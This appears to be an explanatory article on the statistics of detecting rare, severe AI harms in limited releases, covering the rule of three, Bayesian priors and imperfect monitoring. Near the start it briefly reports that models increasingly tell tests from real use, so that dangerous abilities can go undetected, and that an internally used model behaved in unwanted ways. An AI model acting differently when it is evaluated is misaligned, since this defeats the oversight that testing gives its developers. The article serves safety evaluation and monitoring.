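# Detecting rare, severe AI harms in a limited release: the statistics

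## What a limited release is and what it can reveal

A limited release is a period in which only a chosen or capped group of people may use a new AI model. Developers often place one between their own testing and general availability, the point at which anyone may sign up. A staged release is a series of limited releases, each larger than the last, that ends in general availability. An early example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites as a precedent. OpenAI published it in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, the smallest first, and used the gaps to look for problems. Most leading models now run on their developers' own servers, so the stages usually differ in who has access. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google gave the model to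 a very limited group of testers at the end of September 2026. Google opened it to everyone about two weeks later, as announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

A limited release with no reported harms is fair evidence that the model has no common faults, but it is almost no evidence against a harm that affects one user in 100,000.

### Why developers start with a few users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives further reasons why testing before release can miss problems: testers cannot cover every application, some failures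 arise only when a model meets other systems or a hostile user, and some consequences take time to develop.

Real users fill part of that gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for long stretches and opened to limited, monitored use by its own staff. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The main argument for a gradual release, also made in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), is that it gives a developer time to notice unexpected uses and adjust the safeguards.

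The other aim is to limit how many people are at risk while so much is unknown. A developer that controls access can block particular users, cap how much they use the model, switch off features or withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing all of these measures in advance. None of them works once a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), because nobody can recall them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) ranks release options by how much each one reduces effective exposure. In its illustrative calculation for cyberattacks, using the most advanced models of June 2026, only use inside the developer's company fell clearly below the proposed limit on acceptable harm.

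Some limited releases mainly serve purposes other than learning how a model behaves. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives hospitals, governments and telecommunications firms early access so that they can strengthen their defences before attackers get comparable tools. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to, though it objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from other users. Such a release may achieve its purpose and still yield hardly any evidence about what the general public would experience.

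When a limited release is meant partly for learning, that aim conflicts with caution. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes balancing "the need for empirical understanding with the imperative to manage risk". The conflict is stronger than this wording suggests, because if a developer can learn of a harm only when it happens, the chance of learning about it can never exceed the chance that somebody gets hurt. For a rare harm, shrinking the group to a tenth of its size cuts both chances to about a tenth.

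### Exposure, harm rate and detection power

The *cohort* is the group of users who have access during a limited release. An *exposure* is one unit of use in which a harm could occur. The unit can be one conversation, one task that a user hands to an agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself), or one user for one month. Conversations suit harms that a single answer can cause, while user-months suit harms that build up over many sessions, such as growing reliance on bad medical advice.

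The *harm rate*, written p, is the probability that one exposure leads to the harm in question. It is meaningful only if the unit of exposure is specified. If each user holds 30 conversations a month and one conversation in 3 million ends in the harm, about one user in 100,000 suffers it each month. Both figures describe the same danger, but "one in 3 million" sounds thirty times safer, so anyone judging a developer's claim should check which unit it uses. The harm must also be defined before the release starts, because a developer who decides afterwards which events count as severe can easily get a count of zero.

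*Detection power* is the probability that a test of a given size records a harm that occurs at a given rate. Planners can compute it before the release starts. A release with 10% power to detect a real harm has a 90% chance of missing it.

How a harm arises also matters for counting it. Bengio and colleagues separate malfunctions from malicious use, and OpenAI similarly distinguishes models that act against their users' intent from people who use models for harmful purposes. An *accident* here is a harm that arises in ordinary use without any user wanting it, as when an agent erases a clinic's patient records while clearing disk space. *Misuse* is harm that a user causes on purpose with the model's help, as when someone directs an agent to break into the clinic's network. Accidents increase in proportion to use, so doubling the user-months doubles the number of accidents. Misuse depends on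 who is in the cohort, and a single determined person can make thousands of attempts. The simple model below therefore fits accidents better than misuse.

### The binomial model

Think of each exposure as a draw from a very large box of tickets, in which a share p of the tickets carry the harm. The chance that one draw turns out harmless is 1 − p. If the draws are independent, which means that the result of one does not change the odds of the next, the chances multiply. Two draws both turn out harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n exposures:

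chance of no harm in n exposures = (1 − p)^n

A die shows how weak the evidence from a short run can be. The chance of not throwing a six is 5/6, so the chance of throwing four times without a six is (5/6)^4, or about 48%. Four properly made throws without a six therefore don't justify concluding that the die has no six.

The average number of harms in n exposures is n × p. If the developer notices every harm that occurs, the detection power is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is small, the chance of seeing no harms is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718, so it depends almost entirely on np. A release that produces three harms on average has only a 5% chance of producing none. This is the basis of the rule of three, a shortcut for interpreting a release in which no harms were seen. The chance of no harms is 37% when the average is one, and 90% when the average is 0.1.

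Statisticians call this the binomial model. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied it to language models by giving several models the same prompts repeatedly and treating each response as a trial with a fixed probability of failure. The estimated rate was then used to project how many failures continued use would bring. Models that scored similarly when each prompt was sampled only a few times failed at substantially different rates under repeated sampling. Broadwater regards independence as a working approximation. Responses that share a server or other conditions may fail together, and calculations that ignore this will look more certain than they should.

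The model also assumes that p is the same for everybody, which is false because some users run far greater risks than others. An average rate is still good enough if each user's risk is small and the cohort contains high-risk users in the same proportion as the public does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability p of producing the bad behaviour, and calculates the chance of at least one failure as 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. When the probabilities are small, that product depends almost entirely on their sum. For example, 10,000 users who each face a risk of 1 in 100,000 have the same expected number of harms, 0.1, as 10,000 users of whom 9,000 face no risk and 1,000 face a risk of 1 in 10,000. The two groups also have very nearly the same chance of showing no harms.

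### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer gives a new model to 10,000 users for 30 days, and its staff record no severe harm. The developer plans to open the model to 100 million people, which is realistic because almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. Unknown to anyone, the model causes a severe accident for 1 user in 100,000 each month. For simplicity, assume that the monitoring is perfect, that the 10,000 users resemble the public, and that this accident never happens to people who do not use the model.

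One exposure is one user for one month, so n is 10,000 and p is 0.00001. The cohort should have 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 accidents on average, and the chance of none is 0.99999^10,000 = 0.905.

So the limited release had about a 90% chance of recording no accident, which means its detection power was under 10%. If a thousand developers ran the same release with the same flawed model, about 905 would record no accident, about 90 would record one, and about 5 would record two or more. The developer in the example did nothing wrong during those 30 days, and recording no accident was the most likely result.

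At the same rate of 1 in 100,000 users a month, a general release to 100 million users would lead to about 1,000 severe accidents every month. The chance of a month without any is e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain.

With 10,000 users, the first accident takes ten months on average. With 100 million users and the same risk per user, it takes about 43 minutes, if all of them start at once and accidents are spread evenly through the month.

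A release to 10,000 users cannot produce an observed rate equal to the true rate of 1 in 100,000, because that would take a tenth of an accident. One accident gives an observed rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, and no accidents gives a rate of zero. Seeing no accidents is also almost as likely with the flawed model (90%) as with a flawless one (100%), so it does very little to distinguish them.

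### Which harms a small cohort finds

The picture changes quickly as the harm becomes more common. For the same 10,000 users over one month, and the same 100 million afterwards:

| True harm rate per user per month | Average number of cases in the cohort | Chance that the cohort shows at least one | Cases per month after general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | over 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
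| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 |

A harm that affects at least 1 user in 1,000 will almost certainly show up, usually several times, so staff can compare cases and look for a shared cause. Limited releases are most useful for harms at these rates. The failures that OpenAI's staff met during internal use were probably this common, because a limited group is unlikely to run into a problem unless it comes up fairly often in the kind of work that group does. If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, the cohort has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it, so a month without a case doesn't rule it out.

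A small cohort will miss two kinds of harm for reasons the table does not cover. The first is harm that appears slowly. If a harm takes half a year to appear, 30 days of monitoring will not find it at any cohort size. The second is harm that depends on widespread adoption, such as effects on jobs or public debate. These effects hardly occur at all among 10,000 people and emerge only when millions use the model, so there is no fixed p to estimate and the binomial model does not apply.

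Severe harms in the lower rows, at 1 in 10,000 users a month or rarer, are the difficult cases for a planner and the most likely to remain at release. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions each day, so a competent developer will have found and fixed many of the common failures before any outsider gets access, but may not have seen the rare ones. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would be tolerable for garbled emails. If the harm is a death or the loss of a hospital's records, 1,000 cases a month would be a disaster, and a 10,000-user trial beforehand would have had a nine in ten chance of showing none.

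## Work out what zero observed harms shows

The calculations above start from a known harm rate and give the chance of a harm-free release. A developer who has recorded no harms by the end of a limited release doesn't know the rate, but can find an upper bound for it. The standard approach is to reject every rate at which a harm-free release had less than a 5% chance. The highest remaining rate is the upper bound.

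### Deriving the rule of three

The upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of no harm, (1 − p)^n, equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 2.996. Rounding this to 3 gives the rule of three: if no harm occurs in n independent exposures, the harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

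By the Poisson approximation, the probability of observing no harms is about e^(−np), where np is the expected number of harms. When np is 3, that probability is 0.0498. A release with no observed harms is therefore good evidence against any harm rate that should have produced three or more harms on average, and weaker evidence against lower rates.

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is always lower than the rule's estimate. With 10 exposures, it gives 26% and the rule gives 30%. With 30 exposures, the figures are 9.5% and 10%, and with 10,000 the difference is negligible.

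For other confidence levels only the constant changes:

| Confidence level | Chance of a clean result if p is at the bound | Constant | Bound after 10,000 clean exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.3 | 2.3 in 10,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 3.0 | 3.0 in 10,000 |
| 95%, two-sided | 2.5% | 3.7 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 4.6 | 4.6 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.9 in 10,000 |

The 3.7 comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard exact method that gives a lower and an upper limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no observed harms, the lower limit is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports for a batch of model outputs that contained nothing harmful. The upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. Two developers who observe no harms in releases of the same size can therefore correctly report 95% bounds that differ by almost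 a quarter.

### Origin in medicine

Doctors often have to judge a new treatment from a short run of good results. T. A. Louis published the bound in a statistics journal in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell one of the article's examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). A contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up in medical scans, caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent had caused none in its first 167.

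The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so this result gave doctors almost no reason to prefer the new one.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients.

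### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% is how often the method would give a bound above the true harm rate over many uses, not the probability that a particular model's harm rate is below the bound.

Suppose a thousand developers each release a model to 10,000 users for a month, and every model harms slightly more than 3 in 10,000 users in that time. About 950 developers will record at least one harm. The other 50 will record none, apply the rule of three, and wrongly conclude that their harm rate is below 3 in 10,000 a month. The method misleads only 5% of the developers, but that includes every one who recorded no harm. If all thousand models were harmless, every developer would reach the same conclusion and be right. How much to trust a release with no observed harms therefore depends partly on how common harmful models are among those that reach this stage, which the rule of three does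 not take into account.

Tracking many harms separately makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. If a developer monitors 20 kinds of harm and each occurs slightly more often than 3 times in 10,000, on average one of the 20 will show no cases, and the developer will wrongly report it as below the bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) is about methods that allow for this. A simpler method is to divide the 5% chance of error by the number of harms, which for 20 harms raises the bound from 3/n to 6/n. If no harm on the list is observed, the developer can instead treat "any harm on the list" as a single event. The 3/n bound then applies to all the harms combined, and so to each of them.

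### The bound in the example

In the example above, 10,000 user-months without a severe accident give an upper bound of 3 severe accidents per 10,000 user-months. That is 30 times the true rate of 1 in 100,000.

Broadwater multiplies an estimated rate by the volume of use. Multiplying the bound by 100 million users in the same way gives 30,000 severe accidents a month. After a month with no severe accidents, the developer can therefore claim only, at 95% confidence, that general release will cause no more than about 30,000 a month.

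The bound is 3 × (number of public users ÷ number of cohort users). The public is 10,000 times as large as the cohort, so the bound is 30,000 accidents a month. To lower it to 10 accidents a month among 100 million users, the developer would need a month with no accidents among 30 million users.

Counting conversations instead of users doesn't reduce the number of accidents the result allows. If each user has 30 conversations a month, the rule gives a smaller bound of 1 in 100,000 conversations, but that still allows up to 30,000 accidents in the public's 3 billion conversations.

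Readers can't use a report of no severe harms to calculate an upper bound on the harm rate unless the developer also publishes n, the number of exposures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### How large a cohort must be

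Solving the rule for n shows that a release needs about 3/p exposures to have a 95% chance of recording at least one harm that occurs at rate p. The figures below assume perfect monitoring and independent users, so real releases need to be larger.

| True harm rate per user per month | Users for a 50% chance of seeing it in a month | Users for a 95% chance | Users for a 99% chance | Time for 10,000 users to reach a 95% chance |
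|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 25 years |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million | 250 years |

The developer would need 300,000 users, 30 times the cohort it chose, to have a 95% chance of seeing the severe accident in the example. In the last column, ten users for one month count the same as one user for ten months, but the two are not equivalent for harms that develop slowly.

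The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of safety test questions, the largest of which had 2,100. A model that responds harmfully to 1 question in 1,000 has a 12% chance of answering all 2,100 without a harmful response, and a 59% chance of doing so on AdvBench, a well-known set of 520. If the model responds harmfully to 1 question in 100, 299 questions are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

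A cohort of exactly 3/p users can show that the accident rate is below p only if no accidents occur. Suppose a developer wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 and gives 300,000 users access for a month. If the true rate is 1 in a million, a tenth of that limit, there is still a 26% chance of at least one accident. A single accident raises the constant from 3.0 to 4.7, so the bound becomes 1.6 in 100,000 and the developer can't make the claim. A cohort of 475,000 would support the claim with up to one accident, so it would have about a 92% chance of success at the same true rate.

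### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian statistics gives the probability of each possible harm rate after a release with no observed harms. The calculation starts with a *prior*, which is how plausible each rate seemed before the release. It then weights each rate by how likely zero observed harms would be at that rate.

A common starting point is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes it as a common choice in safety work. After n harm-free exposures, each rate p has the weight (1 − p)^n. Added up over all rates from 0 to 1 (strictly, integrated), the weights come to 1/(n + 1). For a run of n + m harm-free exposures, the same sum is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second sum by the first gives the chance that the next m exposures are harm-free, given that the first n were:

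(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so after a clean run of any length, an equally long run without harm is about as likely as not. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, obtained the same result for software that runs continuously. After a failure-free period, the next failure has a 50:50 chance of coming within an equal period.

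In the example, n is 10,000. A second month with the same 10,000 users has a 50% chance of being harm-free. The chance is 9% for a month with 100,000 users and about 1 in 10,000 for the first month after general release to 100 million users.

The uniform prior also gives the rule of three. After n harm-free exposures, the probability that p is below 3/n is about 95%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* derives the rule with both frequentist and Bayesian methods and explains why their conclusions are worded differently. The traditional, or frequentist, approach treats p as a fixed but unknown number, so it can't assign a probability to p being below 3/n. The Bayesian approach can, but the choice of prior has to be justified.

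### The dispute over priors

The uniform prior is hard to defend for an AI model that has already passed its developer's own tests. It implies a 50% chance, before the release, that the model severely harms more than half its users every month, and only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the harm rate is below 1 in 100,000. Winkler and colleagues make the first of these points about medical risks. They also show that other priors intended to be neutral give very different answers when the count is zero. In the contrast agent example, the 95% limit ranges from 1.8% down to almost nothing, depending on the prior.

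The choice matters enormously for a general release. The table shows what three developers with different priors should conclude from the same clean month with 10,000 users:

| Belief before the limited release | Chance of a harm-free first month with 100 million users, before the limited release | The same chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| Every harm rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible | almost zero | 0.01% |
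| 50% that the model is flawless; otherwise every rate is equally plausible | 50% | 99.99% |
| 50% that the model is flawless; otherwise it harms 1 user in 100,000 a month | 50% | 52.5% |

The developer in the middle row ends up nearly certain because the clean month rules out high harm rates, which are the only alternative to a rate of zero under that prior. The last row is closest to the position of a competent developer, whose earlier tests have already ruled out high rates, so the clean month barely changes that developer's beliefs.

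A prior can reasonably give the model some chance of being flawless. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses such a prior to analyse software failures. If no failures have been observed, the estimated chance of completing a future run without failure stays above zero however long the run is, but after a single failure it falls towards zero as the run gets longer. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) similarly notes that one failure in a long series barely changes the estimated chance that the next trial succeeds, but refutes the hypothesis that failure is impossible.

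Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects everything known about the case, which they call being candid. For the new contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate falls to 0.022%, a seventh of the old agent's risk, and their 95% limit is 0.11% instead of 1.8%.

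That is a lot to conclude from 167 patients, among whom the old agent would have caused only a quarter of a reaction on average. The optimism comes from the mathematical form of their prior. Before anyone has tried the new agent, this prior gives it roughly a 70% chance of being at least 150 times safer than the old one. Using background knowledge is sensible, but anyone judging such a claim should ask what the prior implies about very low rates, because the data from a small release cannot correct it.

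They also argue that a cautious estimate of one quantity can lead to an incautious estimate of another. A screening test for a rare genetic disorder had given about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter became the first to test positive. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. A developer comparing two models can make a similar mistake. Using the upper bound as the older model's harm rate makes that model look more dangerous than it probably is, which makes the new one look safer by comparison.

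Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that the rule of three is too pessimistic as an estimate because it gives a worst case. Adding several worst cases makes the total even more pessimistic. Their proposed best estimate is 2/(5n), which approximates the result of Quigley and Revie's earlier method of minimizing the largest expected error. In the example, it gives 4 in 100,000 users a month, or 4,000 accidents after general release. This is closer to the true 1,000 than the rule of three's bound of 30,000 is.

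They are right that 3/n is a poor estimate, but their formula, 2/(5n), is risky as a test of improvement. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in an avoidable death, and a hospital has none among 50 sepsis patients after changing its procedures. Their formula gives a risk of 0.8%, which they take to suggest that the change reduced the risk. But a hospital with the national rate that had changed nothing would have a 61% chance of no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. For a limited release, 2/(5n) can help with budgeting for expected harm, while a claim that the harm rate is below some limit needs the upper bound, 3/n.

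Kaur measures the strength of a clean result without choosing a prior, by comparing how likely the result is under two harm rates. In the example, a clean month is 90.5% as likely with the flawed model as with a flawless one, so the odds that the model is flawed should fall by less than a tenth, whatever they were before. Kaur then considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. For this regulator, the evidence must shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 from half that rate to this standard takes about 921,000 clean trials, three times the 300,000 in the cohort table.

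### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers who build aircraft software ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish reliability at this level.

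A popular AI model accumulates exposure much faster than an aircraft. General release to 100 million users produces 100 million user-months in the first month, enough to find a harm that affects 1 user in 10 million. The evidence can therefore be collected, but most of it arrives after the public has been exposed.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether combining several safeguards could achieve extreme reliability. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not show one. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. An AI developer also assumes independence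 when it multiplies the failure rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate filter, and a small limited release provides too little data to check this assumption.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. An observer with no prior knowledge needs to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion without failure. Someone who requires a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand must essentially believe, before testing starts, that the system meets the requirement.

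They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, and found little. One candidate was a good development record. If ten earlier products from the same process all met the requirement, the uniform prior gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, and even that assumes the new product resembles the old ones. They knew of no convincing way to measure such resemblance for software. The assumption looks at least as doubtful for successive AI models, which can gain new abilities from one version to the next.

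Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In test data from one military-style command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures at that point, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the system for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. If a developer changes the model or its safeguards partway through a limited release, the cautious course is to restart the count of clean exposures at that point.

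The same problem arose with self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, so test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale.

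*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its miles without accidents. Nobody would develop such a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety beforehand. The writer and colleagues reworked the calculation to include that confidence but still found strong claims hard to prove, because the result depended heavily on how much initial confidence they could justify.

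Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and deny that they set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the confidence required and how much failure-free operation the developer can feasibly observe. Faster computers had already raised it by making very large simulated tests possible. The doubts are then about whether the test set-up is trustworthy and whether the program that judges the results can recognise a failure.

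## Correct for missed reports, clustered users and unrepresentative cohorts

The bound 3/n assumes that the developer notices every harm, that exposures are independent, that the cohort resembles the public and that harms appear before the release ends. Real releases break all of these assumptions to some degree, which usually makes 3/n too low. Most corrections are simple multiplications, but they require quantities that developers rarely measure.

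### Harms that the monitoring misses

*Sensitivity* (s) is the share of the harms that occur which the developer's monitoring notices. If an exposure leads to the harm with probability p, it leads to a recorded harm with probability p × s. A release with no recorded harms therefore shows only that p × s is below 3/n, which gives

p < 3/(n × s)

If the monitoring in the example detects only 20% of accidents, the bound rises from 3 to 15 in 10,000, which is consistent with up to 150,000 accidents a month among 100 million users. The cohort needed for a 95% chance of recording an accident that affects 1 user in 100,000 rises from 300,000 to 1.5 million users.

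A sensitivity of 20% would be good by the standards of medicine, where doctors report suspected side effects voluntarily. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) compared such reports with the results of intensive monitoring in 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%, which means a sensitivity of 15% and, in the example, a bound of 20 in 10,000. Even life-threatening reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, which makes the skin detach. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. Users of an AI model may report an even smaller share of harms, because many will never connect the harm with the model.

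Automated monitoring can be just as weak. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, people who read the full transcripts found 9 recurring problems, of which the automatic check had caught 2. In another batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check had flagged nothing. By the rule of three, 0 catches in 23 defects puts the check's sensitivity s below about 13% with 95% confidence, and s may be zero. As s approaches zero, 3/(n × s) grows without limit, so a clean record from that check supports no bound.

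The language model that scored these conversations flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of the notes described errors in confirming orders or tracking the cart. Its scoring form had no category for such errors, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scores also had no effect on whether a conversation passed. Sensitivity therefore has to cover every step from the harm to the developer's published count, including the staff who act on an alert.

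Measuring s requires confirmed cases, and a rare harm produces few of them. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 confirmed cases, and a sensitivity of 80% takes about 245. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports a target of 100 confirmed violations in test data. Finding that many was difficult even with deliberate sampling of flagged transcripts, and the sensitivity estimates still had wide intervals.

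A developer can stage cases instead. Suppose staff plant 20 fake accidents in the traffic and the monitoring finds 16. The estimate of s is 80%, but its lower 95% limit is about 60%. Cautiously using the lower limit makes the bound in the example 5 in 10,000. The limit on s and the bound on the harm rate each have a 5% chance of error, so the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence. Staged accidents are probably easier to spot than real ones, so even 60% may be too high. A statement that "no severe harms were reported", with no figure for sensitivity, is not corrected for missed reports.

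### False alarms

*Specificity* is the share of harmless exposures that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. For rare harms even an excellent specificity produces mostly false alarms. Take a harm that occurs in 1 of 100,000 messages, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In 10 million messages it would give these results on average:

| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Total |
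|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Real measurements have the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that such estimates may change materially as its methods improve. At that rate, the detector in the table would flag about 11 harmless messages for every harmful one it flagged.

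In principle, a developer can work back from the alarms to the true rate. The alarms consist of harms that the detector catches and harmless messages that it flags by mistake. If f is the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity), then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct surveys that rely on an imperfect test:

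p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

For the table this is (0.1009% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which is 1 in 100,000, as it should be.

Subtracting the expected false alarms makes the estimated harm rate very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If f is 0.099%, the same alarms give an estimated harm rate of 2.1 in 100,000, and if f is 0.101%, the estimate is negative. Measuring f to within 1% of its value would take roughly 10 million messages that people had confirmed as harmless. Even if f were known exactly, the estimate would be unreliable, because the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 100 either way, more than the 90 true alarms.

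False positives also complicated the antibody survey in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020), even though antibodies were much more common than the harms considered here. The test was positive for 1.5% of the people surveyed, with a 95% interval of 1.11% to 1.97%. But it had also been positive for 3 of 371 samples known to be free of antibodies, and that false-positive rate of 0.8% could account for more than half of the survey's positives. One standard method that included the uncertainty about the test gave an interval of 0.20% to 3.50%.

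In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report that Pinterest applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 99% of the measured rate, far beyond what the correction can repair.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the Rogan–Gladen estimator with prediction-powered inference, which averages an AI judge's verdicts over a large set of outputs and subtracts the judge's average error on a small random set labelled by people. They prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. However, the labelled set must include harmful cases to reveal what the judge misses, and if 1 in 100,000 messages is harmful, a random set of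 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one.

For a severe harm in a limited release, it is usually better to have people read every alarm. The 10,000 users in the example hold about 300,000 conversations in a month, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces about 300 false alarms, which a small team can check. The team then only has to correct for missed harms.

Larger releases need sampling, and Dobi and colleagues use a risk score to choose which items to examine without biasing the estimate. Suppose the score puts 1% of 10 million messages in a high-risk group. Reviewers read 1 in 10 of those messages and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about 20,000 in all. Each confirmed harm then counts as 10 if it came from the high-risk group and as 1,000 if it came from the rest. The estimated total is right on average, but a single case from the low-risk group adds 1,000 to it. The number of flagged conversations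 is not a reliable estimate of the number of harms, because it includes false alarms and leaves out harms that were never flagged. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but can miss more harms, so a developer who does this also needs to measure how far sensitivity has fallen.

### Audits that need several cases

The rule of three assumes that one case is enough to detect a harm. An auditor looking for unknown kinds of failure usually needs several, because a single odd response does not reveal a pattern.

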